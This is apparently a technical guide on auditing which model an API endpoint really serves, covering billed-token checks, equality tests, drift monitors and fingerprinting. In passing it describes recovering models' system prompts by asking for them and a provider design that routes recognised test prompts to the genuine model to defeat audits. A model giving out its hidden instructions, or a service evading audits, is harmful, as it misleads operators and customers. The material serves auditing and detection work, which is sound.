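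The tool-choice test offers a model several tools that would do a task equally well, such as four calendar functions with different names, and records which one it calls. The researchers repeated each of 20 tasks 50 times with the tools in random order, then compared the distributions of choices. The comparison distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. An added prompt often changes a reply's wording without changing the choice of tool, which would explain the low number of false alarms. However, the long prompt changed the format in which Gemma-3-1B called tools, and instructions from an agent product caused false alarms for two of six models.

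Methods that look for the closest match among many models tolerate added text better than tests of equality, because a model's answers can shift and still be closest to the right profile. Parikh asked each of 14 models the same 31 one-word questions twice and compared the answers with his 94 profiles. He identified the right model 98% of the time without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a prompt that named the model Ava.

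### The billed-token check

Providers charge for input tokens, usually including those they add themselves, so the bill can reveal hidden text. The tester sends a short message without a system prompt and compares the number of input tokens billed with the number expected from the model's published tokenizer and chat template. If the bill shows a surplus, the tester repeats this with messages of different lengths. A constant surplus suggests a fixed block of added text, while one that varies with the message suggests a different tokenizer.

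For models with unpublished tokenizers, only a rough comparison is possible. In October 2026, Parikh sent "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter. He was billed for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o, 181 with MiniMax M3, 243 with Writer's Palmyra X5 and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Different tokenizers could account for only a few tokens on such a short question. Grok's surplus was the same for every message he tried, and from the second call onward the bill listed 1,152 tokens as cached, which means the server had already processed the same text. Parikh could not see the added text or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's developer had added it.

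The check gives only a lower bound on the added text, so a bill without a surplus does not show that the model received only the tester's message. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all gave the correct date in both of Parikh's samples. A model's weights do not contain today's date, so some part of the service must have supplied it. Yet the bill was 11 tokens for each OpenAI model and 12 for Muse Spark. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed for 11 tokens but did not give the correct date, which suggests that the 11 tokens covered the question alone.

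A surplus also does not show that the provider has substituted another model. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints had higher bills than other providers of the same model, but 15 of those 19 still matched the model they claimed to serve. *AgentProv* reports that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints deviated from the official template's token count. This is not the share with hidden prompts, because some counts were lower than expected or varied between calls. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus, which was one token at five of them and no more than 25 at the rest.

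Testers can also send their own system prompt, which replaces the default one on many services. At a Kimi K2.5 endpoint, this reduced the surplus from 19 tokens to one. At two other endpoints that Parikh tried, the surplus remained, so testers cannot assume that a custom prompt removes everything the provider adds.

### Routing and mixed references

If the tester does not choose a provider, an aggregator may send successive requests to different ones. Parikh made ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, and four had the token counts of an endpoint that was serving another model. Pooled results from the ten replies would have described a mixture of models.

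Providers of the same model also use different default settings. Parikh sent the same request to 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned before answering on at least 99% of calls at 11 endpoints, on none at three, and on 38% at the last. The same setting, whether the model reasons by default, made other providers' Kimi K2.5 endpoints look like Kimi K2.

Reference answers can be mixed in the same way, and repeating the questions may not reveal it. The mismatched endpoint supplied an estimated 17% of Parikh's Mistral Small 3.2 profile but accounted for 64% of one batch, collected on September 30, so the profile partly reflected where OpenRouter sent requests that day. The mixing had little effect on his audit, since 90 of the 91 matching endpoints he could recheck against the rebuilt profiles still matched, and the other fell narrowly to second place. But his method only had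 to find the closest of 94 models, and a test for smaller differences, such as quantization, would probably be more sensitive to a mixed reference.

A provider may treat requests differently if it recognises them as part of an audit, so pinning a provider does not guarantee that a test represents its normal service.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The resulting error stays the same from one request to the next, unlike the effect of batch size, so averaging over many replies does not remove it.

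Text alone often fails to reveal 8-bit quantization. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. All the classifiers were between 48% and 52% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. According to earlier work they cite, the same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models. In *AgentProv*, all three tests also accepted 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the originals. MET and RUT rejected the 4-bit copies of both models, while the tool-choice test rejected only the Llama copy.

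Tests can sometimes detect an 8-bit copy of a model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, detected an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B at the first check after the switch. They compared 800 replies at a time, whereas the classifiers judged each text separately. The number of replies cannot fully explain their success, because MET used 1,250 completions in *AgentProv* and still missed the 8-bit copies. The studies used different models and prompts, so they do not establish which method is more sensitive. The control therefore has to be a quantized copy of the model under test.

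### Changes during the test

An endpoint can also change between two sets of probes, even when the model name includes a date. According to Anthropic documentation that Zhu and Zhang quote, changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" while the weights stay fixed.

Leshin and colleagues built a system called Stability Monitor to detect such changes. It regularly sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a vector of numbers. For each prompt, it compares the earlier and later replies using the energy distance:

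$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random replies from the earlier set, $Y$ and $Y'$ are random replies from the later set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as replies from different sets become further apart, on average, than replies from the same set. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, then shuffles the replies between the sets to see how large a total would arise by chance. To limit false alarms from repeated testing, it combines the results using a method designed for continuous monitoring.

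Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they hosted themselves, changing the model family, version, serving software, quantization or temperature. The system ran hourly checks and detected changes to the first four at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, so a small difference in settings could go undetected for a whole day of testing.

An alarm does not identify what changed. In December 2025, the system raised one for an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. Constant alarms could occur because a provider sends requests to different machines, even if the model stays the same.

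Logprobs make monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and repeat this about ten times. They average the logprob of each candidate token, because logprobs fluctuate even between identical requests, and compare the averages with earlier ones. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by only one step of fine-tuning. An altered version scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for MET. They estimate that hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with MET. However, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned logprobs.

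Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes occur independently at these rates, the chance that an endpoint changes at least once in three months is about 42% at Fireworks and 18% at Chutes. The method does not distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, but any of these can make a three-month-old reference misleading.

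### Checklist for a round of probes

1. **Pin the provider.** Name it in the request, turn off automatic fallbacks to other providers, and use a dated model name where one exists, because providers can redirect or retire undated ones.
2. **Fix the settings and check that they work.** Set the temperature, reply length, reasoning mode and system prompt explicitly. Zhu and Zhang found one provider that rejected temperature 0 and a case where a reply exceeded the requested token limit 39-fold.
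3. **Log the metadata.** Save each complete request and response with the time, provider, returned model name, system fingerprint, finish reason, and billed input, output and cached tokens.
4. **Repeat on the same day and on other days.** Runs a few hours apart show the endpoint's ordinary variation, which the tester needs in order to judge a difference between days.
5. **Query the reference the same day.** Pin its provider too, use the same settings, and alternate between the reference and the target so that both sets of replies cover the same hours.

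## Weighing what a model says about itself

Once a tester has fixed the provider and settings, the easiest probe is to ask the model what it is. The reply is a measurement whose error rate depends on the model, the wording of the question and the fact it asks for.

### How often models name the wrong maker

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) asked 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" Seven of them (26%) showed what the paper calls identity confusion, which includes claiming to be another model or naming another company as their developer. In *Just Ask*, a similar share of models, 11 of 41 (27%), named the wrong developer.

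This match doesn't establish a stable rate of about one in four. With so few models, the 95% intervals run from about 11% to 46% for the first result and from 14% to 43% for the second. The definitions also differ, since Li and colleagues' definition covers, for example, a model that gives another company's API link, while *Just Ask* counted models that named the wrong developer. Six of the 41 models in *Just Ask* were community fine-tunes, whose "developer" could mean either whoever fine-tuned the model or the company that trained its base model.

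If a single false name is enough to count a model as confused, the share of confused models also depends on how many times the tester asks each one. A model that gives a false name in 5% of replies has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries and a 92% chance in fifty.

*STEMMA* instead reports the share of conversations in which a model gave a false identity. Most of its 12 prompts put the question inside a story or a puzzle. One has the model complete the recorded introduction to a museum exhibit about itself. When the reply was evasive, another model sent up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A reply that named both the right maker and a wrong one counted as wrong. The rates therefore measure how easily an unusual conversation can get a model to misidentify itself, and *STEMMA* assumes that models answer direct questions adequately.

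A manual check of some of *STEMMA*'s verdicts found that the judge did not consistently separate direct false statements from hedged ones. These errors distort the strict rate but not the lenient rate, which adds the two categories together.

The table sets these results beside two that the earlier discussion of repeated questions used.

| Source | Models | What the tester asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
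| Li and colleagues | 27 | Identity, in direct questions | 7 models confused (26%) |
| *Just Ask* | 41 | The model's instructions, including who developed it | 11 models named the wrong developer (27%) |
| *STEMMA* | 16 | Model, company or country, mostly in indirect questions | Direct false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model |
| *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* | 4 reasoning models | Model family | 314 of 320 answers right (98%) |
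| *Say Shibboleth* | 15, running as agents | Model name | 7,854 of 16,925 answers wrong (46%) |

The last two rows fit the idea that models report their family more reliably than their exact name, although the studies used different models and questions. The reasoning models' 98% applies only to the family, so it is no reason to trust a version number in the same reply.

An error rate can also become outdated when a new version of the model is released. In *STEMMA*, the strict rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and MiniMax's rate fell by 20 points between M2.5 and M2.7. *STEMMA* suggests that developers had strengthened the newer models' identity training but did not test this. A tester should measure the rate on a trusted copy of the model in question, using the same wording, because an average over other models could be far from the right value.

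### Where false answers come from

One cause of false self-descriptions is training data that contains text by or about other chatbots. Li and colleagues describe Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who asked for API details to an OpenAI page. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said that widely used datasets contained OpenAI links.

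To test for copying more generally, Li and colleagues compared the distributions of models' outputs. Versions of the same model had similar distributions, while the confused models' distributions differed significantly from those of other models. They concluded that the confusion came from hallucination (fluent but false output), not reuse. This is good evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which a company puts its own name on someone else's model. It doesn't exclude training on another model's replies, which could pass on the name while leaving the output distribution quite different. A false name is therefore weak evidence of either kind of copying.

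The language of a question can also affect the answer. Li and colleagues list reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a Baidu model, when users asked in Chinese. Google's Bard said in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, and kept to this answer when the user switched to English. The switch probably had no effect because the earlier answers were already part of the model's input. A tester should ask each question in a new conversation and try more than one language.

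Many wrong version names arise because a model's training text was written before its release. When users asked GPT-4 through the API which version it was, it answered "GPT-3" or "GPT-3.5", the models released before it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complains that products built on language models answer questions about themselves badly for the same reason. He praises Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, whose system prompt instructs the model to fetch the official documentation when a user asks about the tool. Such an answer is only as accurate and current as the documentation, so a tester should record whether the model had access to the web.

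The system prompt can also give a model a false name, which affects more than its answers to direct questions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lists of words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each word. Some lists mixed words such as "I" and "me" with words such as "they" and "them". When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 98% of its answers fitted the pattern of GPT as "me" and Gemini as "not me", compared with only 6% when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less in the same comparison. The share of its answers that fitted its true name fell from 81% to 44%. Each condition used 240 separate requests.

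The researchers also told the models that they were Kingo, an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI. The models then associated positive words with Ramp AI, even though they couldn't have learned anything about it in training. A subtle question therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the influence of a system prompt, because the answer can still depend on the assigned name.

Finally, a question that names a model family can prompt a false answer. When the same researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions like "Which version of Claude are you?", both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. A useful control is to ask the same question with an invented name, such as "Kingo". If the model claims to be a version of Kingo, its acceptance of a real name in the same question is very weak evidence of its identity. The main test should use an open question that mentions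 no maker or model.

### Which statements carry weight

A model's self-report deserves more trust when the model could plausibly have learned the right answer. Developers have good reason to teach a model its maker and family, and they can write many training examples for this. A family name also carries over between releases, so older web pages about Claude or Qwen give the right family for a new Claude or Qwen. Those pages don't mention the new model's exact version, and developers often don't include enough training examples of it to outweigh the older names.

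Answers about technical details usually have less support in the training data. Developers of closed models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so they have little reason to put those counts in training examples. Cai and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of answers about parameter count and quantization were right, which fits this explanation. Answers about the number of layers have the same problem. A model can easily give a number typical of published models, which will look plausible whether or not it is correct.

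Statements about training methods are often true but uninformative. "I was trained on a large body of text and then refined with human feedback" describes almost every chatbot, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A claim about a particular algorithm or dataset would distinguish models better if it were reliable. But it has no more support than a model's claim about its number of layers, unless the developer put the information in the training examples or the system prompt.

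When models in *STEMMA* named the wrong maker, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so an endpoint that names a small company gives stronger evidence of its maker than one that names OpenAI. Suppose 80% of a small company's models name that company, and 0.5% of other models do. The likelihood ratio is 160, so an answer naming the company raises the probability that it made the model from 2% to about 77%.

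A false-claim rate of 0.5% would be hard to establish. Even if none of 41 other models named the company, the rate could be as high as 7% at the one-sided 95% level. At 7%, the likelihood ratio would be about 11, and the probability would rise from 2% to only about 19%. Rare names are better evidence, but a tester has to be careful not to overstate the difference.

A tester may also find that an endpoint sold as model X names another company as its developer. Suppose the prior probability of substitution is 4%, close to the share of mismatched endpoints in Parikh's audit, and that a substituted model would name another company 70% of the time. How strongly the reply suggests substitution then depends on how often the genuine X also names another company.

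| How often the genuine model names another company | Likelihood ratio for substitution | Probability of substitution after one such reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 59% |
| 27% | 2.6 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 5% |

The rate in the middle row comes from *Just Ask*, and the other two are invented. Models in *STEMMA* differ enough to make all three rows realistic. An accusation of substitution based on the name alone would usually be premature, but it becomes much more reasonable if a trusted copy of X has answered the same question correctly many times.

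The opposite result, an endpoint that names X as expected, is weaker evidence when providers may be dishonest. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model can add a system prompt telling it to identify itself as X. If the provider does this every time and the model complies, its endpoint will name X at least as often as a genuine one.

### Hunter Alpha

The anonymous OpenRouter model that many developers mistook for DeepSeek V4 gave several accurate self-reports, but they did not identify its maker. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reports that the chatbot declined to name its developer and quotes its reply: "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length." The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. Reuters also reported that the chatbot described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave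 May 2025 as the end of its training data.

The chatbot's short list of known facts looks like one that someone had given it, and a text posted on the code-sharing site GitHub the day after the launch supports this interpretation. The text, *hunter alpha model system prompt* (DiyarD, 2026), purports to be the model's complete instructions. These instructions give the model a name, size, context length and training cutoff, and forbid it to speculate about its creators or name a real company as its maker. The table compares the chatbot's list and these instructions with what Xiaomi published when it revealed the model as a test build of MiMo-V2-Pro.

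| Topic | What the chatbot told Reuters | The posted instructions | Xiaomi's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | A Chinese AI model | A Chinese AI model | The maker is Xiaomi, a Chinese company |
| Main training language | Chinese | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Size | Said it knew its parameter scale | 1 trillion parameters | Over 1 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active |
| Context window | Said it knew the length | 1 million tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
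| Training cutoff | May 2025 | May 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Developer | Declined to identify it | Engineers interested in artificial general intelligence | Xiaomi |

If the posted text is genuine, the chatbot's answer about the model's size was accurate because the operator had written the size into the instructions. A false figure there would probably have produced a false answer. The operator would also have been the common source of the profile page, the instructions and the chatbot's replies, so their agreement would have added very little evidence.

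The match between the posted text and the conversation with Reuters does not establish that the text is genuine, since both came from the same model. Xiaomi could have fine-tuned the model on those few facts, and the model could then have made up instructions around them. The text includes an instruction to imagine speaking to someone in March 2026, the correct month. This favours a real system prompt, because a model's weights would not normally contain the current date. However, the user could have mentioned the date earlier in the conversation or edited the text. The copy may also not be exact, since it contains spelling mistakes such as "grout" for "group". On the four-grade scale, the claim that this was Hunter Alpha's system prompt is consistent with the evidence but not corroborated.

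DeepSeek was one plausible Chinese maker, and Zhipu, the company behind GLM, was another. Zhipu had tested a model on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha a month earlier, and Reuters reports that Zhipu confirmed this five days after Pony Alpha appeared.

Daniel Dewhurst, the engineer who relied on reasoning style, argued that style is hard to disguise and reflects how a model was trained. He may have noticed a real similarity. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi's* reports that Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, runs Xiaomi's model team, so shared methods could have led to a shared style, although nobody has established that they did. Even a real similarity in style would have supported only some connection with DeepSeek's methods or data, not the stronger claim that DeepSeek made the model.

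Xiaomi's disclosure confirms who made Hunter Alpha but is weaker evidence of the test build's exact size. The published figure is Xiaomi's own claim and describes MiMo-V2-Pro after another week of work. Xiaomi later released the weights of the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so anyone can count its 1.02 trillion parameters, but that count doesn't apply to Hunter Alpha.

### Checking a claimed system prompt

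Text that a model outputs as its system prompt is another self-report, even if it is long and detailed. The best check is to compare it with a copy from outside the model. Developers sometimes publish their system prompts or include them in software that customers install.

For a part of Claude Code that explores files, *Just Ask* compared the text recovered from the model with text that Piebald AI had obtained from the software package. The wording differed, but a program that converts texts into vectors and compares their meaning gave a similarity of 0.94. This is strong evidence that the recovered text captured much of the real content. Unlike both accounts of Hunter Alpha's instructions, the package text did not come from the model.

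The similarity score of 0.94 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because instructions for two unrelated coding assistants may also have similar meanings. A tester can get a baseline by comparing the recovered text with the prompts of several other products. The 0.94 is unremarkable if those comparisons give 0.9, but much more convincing if they give 0.5.

It also helps to measure both the share of recovered instructions that appear in a published version and the share of published instructions that were recovered. Suppose a recovered text contains 40 instructions, of which 30 appear in a published version with 60. Then 75% of the recovered instructions are supported, but the recovered text covers only 50% of the published version. A single similarity score could hide both the ten unsupported instructions and the thirty missing ones. The unsupported instructions might come from a different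 version, so they are not necessarily false, but the tester should not present them as confirmed.

A match between two texts is stronger evidence when the instruction they share is unusual. Many invented prompts would include an instruction to be helpful, so finding one in both texts adds little. Willison (2026) quotes a much stranger line from OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. A model without access to that text would be very unlikely to invent the same list, so a match would be strong evidence that the model had access to it.

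A match between a line in the model's reply and a published system prompt does not show that the line was in the current system prompt if the model could have learned it elsewhere. Later models may be trained on a published prompt, and a model with web access may find it during the conversation. The strongest comparison is between a reply recorded with web access turned off and a version of the prompt that became public only afterward.

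The recovered text and the text it is compared with must also come from the same version of the product. Willison reports that version 0.128.0 of Codex's command-line program, from April 2026, added a feature for pursuing a goal over many steps. The feature works mainly through two files of instructions that the program inserts at the end of a turn. An accurate text recovered before that update would not contain those instructions, and a later one might not either, because they were not part of the opening system prompt. The tester should therefore record the product, version, date and active features before deciding that a difference is an error.

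### Why agreement does not exclude invention

When no published copy of the system prompt exists, testers often ask the model for it several times and trust the parts that recur. *Just Ask* formalises this with a consistency score, which averages the similarity of texts obtained by repeating one type of request and the similarity of texts obtained through different types. A score of at least 0.7 counts as successful recovery. *Just Ask* argues that different requests are likely to produce similar texts if those texts reflect a real system prompt and not a hallucination.

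Agreement between replies rules out an invention that changes at random from one reply to the next, but not one that is typical of the model. All the requests go to the same weights, which can repeatedly produce the same invented description of an assistant's instructions, just as Qwen3-Max answered 42 to all thirty of Bruckner's requests for a random number. Varying the wording makes the replies less dependent on one another, but they still come from the same weights.

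The results in *Just Ask* give reason to suspect that invented text can pass a consistency check. All 41 models passed the consistency threshold, including the 11 that named the wrong developer. A company has no obvious reason to name a competitor as the developer in its own system prompt. Some of the 11 could be fine-tunes that named the base model's maker, or endpoints with false instructions. For any that were neither, the model probably invented at least the part of the recovered text that named the developer, and the consistency check did not catch it.

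The contents of the recovered texts are also ambiguous. *Just Ask* found that 96% included a principle of harmlessness, 91% helpfulness and 89% honesty, and took this as evidence that the industry had converged on the same framework. But post-training commonly teaches these principles, so a model without a system prompt could produce them when asked to describe its instructions. *Just Ask* accessed the models through OpenRouter, where *AgentProv* rarely found a constant surplus of billed tokens and never one above 25. The two studies may have used different endpoints, and providers may not bill for everything they add. Still, it would be surprising if nearly all 41 models had long hidden prompts.

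The most useful control is the same model with no system prompt, preferably on the tester's own server. If the same requests still produce a stable set of instructions, then getting stable instructions from the target is weak evidence that it has a real prompt. *Just Ask* also ran experiments on four models whose system prompts were known. Those experiments can show how much of a real prompt the method recovers, but a model without a system prompt is needed to measure how often the method reports one that isn't there.

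Suppose the method reports a stable prompt for 95% of models that have one and 60% of models that do not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.6, so a positive report raises a 50% prior to about 61%. If the second rate is 5%, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95%. The same consistency score can therefore be nearly useless or quite persuasive, depending on how often the method reports a stable prompt for control models that have none.

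Two other checks do not depend on the model's account of its instructions. The first compares the length of the recovered text with the number of tokens billed. If the text contains 1,500 tokens and the bill for a short message shows 1,480 more tokens than the message contains, the close match supports the claim. A surplus of zero counts against it, though not conclusively.

The second check is whether the model's behaviour matches the instructions attributed to it. The posted Hunter Alpha instructions forbade several common fonts, including Inter and Roboto, as the main typeface of a web page. A tester could have asked one model for fifty web pages with these instructions and fifty without them, and counted how often the fonts appeared. If they appeared much less often with the instructions, that would show the instructions could produce the behaviour. A similarly low rate in Hunter Alpha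 would then support the font instruction, although training could have produced the same habit. This evidence would not confirm the claims in the same text about the model's size or training cutoff.

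## Checking which model answers behind an API

Testers can compare a model's replies with those of known models instead of relying on what the model says about itself. An equality test checks whether an endpoint's replies have the same distribution as those of one reference model. Identification finds which of many known models the replies resemble most. An endpoint can fail an equality test and still resemble the advertised model more than any other, because a provider's settings can change the replies without making them look like another model's.

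### Equality tests on repeated prompts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from a reference model and from the endpoint. They compare the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are reference replies, $y$ and $y'$ are endpoint replies to the same prompt, and $k$ measures how similar two replies are. The version of $k$ that worked best counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. If the endpoint runs the reference model unchanged, a reference reply and an endpoint reply should match as often as two replies from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

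Suppose the prompt asks for a random number, the reference answers "42" 70% of the time and "37" 30% of the time, and the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.50, as do a reference reply and an endpoint reply. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

Samples from identical models also differ a little by chance. The tester can allow for this by shuffling the replies between the two sets, as Stability Monitor does. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

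Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked. A watermark biases a model's choice of words so that its maker can recognise the text later. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected the change in about three of four runs. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning in more than half of runs after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

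Counting matches position by position can miss differences in how words are combined. If a reference model answers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and an endpoint answers "New Angeles" and "Los York" equally often, each word is equally common at each position in both sets of answers, so the MMD is exactly zero. Real substitutes are unlikely to differ in this way, but a result near zero does not prove that two distributions are equal.

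### A test with one call per prompt

An API provider that receives the same prompt ten times may detect an audit. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending each prompt to the API once and taking the repeated samples from their own copy of the model. The prompts can then be ordinary user requests.

For each reply, they use the reference model to rank every possible next token by probability and look up where the tokens in the reply come in that ranking. A reply made up of likely tokens gets a low score, and one with many unlikely tokens gets a high score. They then calculate where the endpoint's reply falls among $m$ reference replies to the same prompt:

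$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\text{number of lower reference scores} + U_i \times \text{number of equal ones}\right)$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of 50 reference replies score lower than the endpoint's reply and 4 tie with it, $r_i$ falls between 0.60 and 0.68.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the values of $r_i$ from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often chooses tokens the reference considers unlikely would produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

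$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02, while values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A real test would use many more prompts.

Zhu and colleagues report that their test detects quantization, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts and complete substitution more often than the MMD test with the same number of API calls. However, the tester has to run the genuine model locally and read its token probabilities, which is impossible for closed models and expensive for the largest open ones. The MMD test needs only text, so its reference can be another API that the tester trusts.

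### What the tests miss

A pass is stronger evidence that an API serves the advertised model when the test is more likely to detect a substitute. Suppose a test has a 5% false alarm rate and detects a quantized copy 77% of the time. The advertised model passes with probability 0.95 and the quantized copy with probability 0.23, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of the advertised model. If the test detects the copy only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and a pass is almost no evidence.

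The lower figure is realistic for some models. When Cai and colleagues used the MMD test to look for 8-bit copies of smaller models, it detected them less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is its false alarm rate on an honest endpoint. Gao and colleagues had found that the same test had high power against 8-bit copies, so a tester can't rely on a published figure for the test's power. Cai and colleagues' text classifiers also failed, so passing a text-only test is poor evidence that a provider has not quantized a model to 8 bits.

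A provider can also mix the two models. Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent only some requests to an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, the power of the test fell to about 5%. It fell this far because the MMD is a squared distance. If a share $s$ of the replies comes from the substitute, the mixture differs from the genuine model by $s$ times the full difference, so the MMD is $s^2$ times its full value. At 20% substitution, the MMD is 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

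Collecting more replies will not help if the provider recognises the test prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a service that compares each request with known test questions, sends any match to the genuine model, and sends other requests to a cheaper one. Unpublished prompts that resemble normal use are harder to recognise.

### A different distribution is not a different model

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models through nine providers. They compared each endpoint with a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of Meta's published weights and flagged it only if it differed from both. This rule makes the test less likely to detect an altered model, but it does not raise the false alarm rate. An endpoint that serves the published model matches one of the copies, and the chance of failing that comparison is already limited to the chosen significance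 level.

The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's. The endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra and Together always passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses, adding that no provider saw the results before publication. The result sometimes depended on the prompts. For example, Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming tasks and chat.

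By MMD, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. But three of Perplexity's continuations of one passage about a book gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while continuations from Meta's weights varied. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that Perplexity's replies were less random. They had requested temperature 1, but the genuine weights could produce this pattern if the provider ignored the request and used a lower temperature. *AgentProv* found that an added system prompt can also cause a rejection.

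If an equality test finds a difference between an endpoint and the reference model, the tester should rerun it with the reference model at a lower temperature, with a generic system prompt or with fewer bits per weight. If one of these changes removes the difference, the provider's configuration is enough to explain it. If none does, the tester can check which other model the endpoint resembles.

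### Identification from one-word answers

LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025), an early identification method, sends eight specially chosen queries and passes the replies to a trained classifier. According to Parikh, LLMmap identifies 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, but a trained classifier does not show which replies led to its result. Parikh's method uses only counts, so a person can check the result by reading the answers.

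He asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell", each with the instruction to reply with one word. A model's profile records how often it gave each answer. To identify an endpoint, he asks it some of the same questions and gives each model $m$ a score:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{i} \log \frac{g_i + 0.1}{t_i + 0.1\,v_i}$$

The sum covers every answer $i$ from the endpoint. $g_i$ is the number of times model $m$ gave the same answer to the same question, and $t_i$ is the total number of answers to that question in model $m$'s profile. $v_i$ is one more than the number of different answers to that question across all the models. The fraction estimates the probability that model $m$ would give the endpoint's answer, and the model with the highest score is the best match.

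Suppose an endpoint answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Model A gave this answer in six of eight samples and model B in none. With 0.1 added to each count and the same denominator for both models, the answer favours A over B by a factor of 6.1/0.1, or 61. If the endpoint instead answers "lavender", which model C gave seven times out of eight and model D eight times, the answer favours D over C by a factor of only 8.1/7.1, or 1.14. Answers that few models give therefore provide most of the information.

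Without the added 0.1, the single answer "petrichor" would reduce B's probability to zero, even if every other answer fitted B perfectly. Eight samples are too few to conclude that a model never gives a particular answer.

Parikh built the profiles from six of each model's eight samples per question and tested the method on the other two. Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each |
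|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

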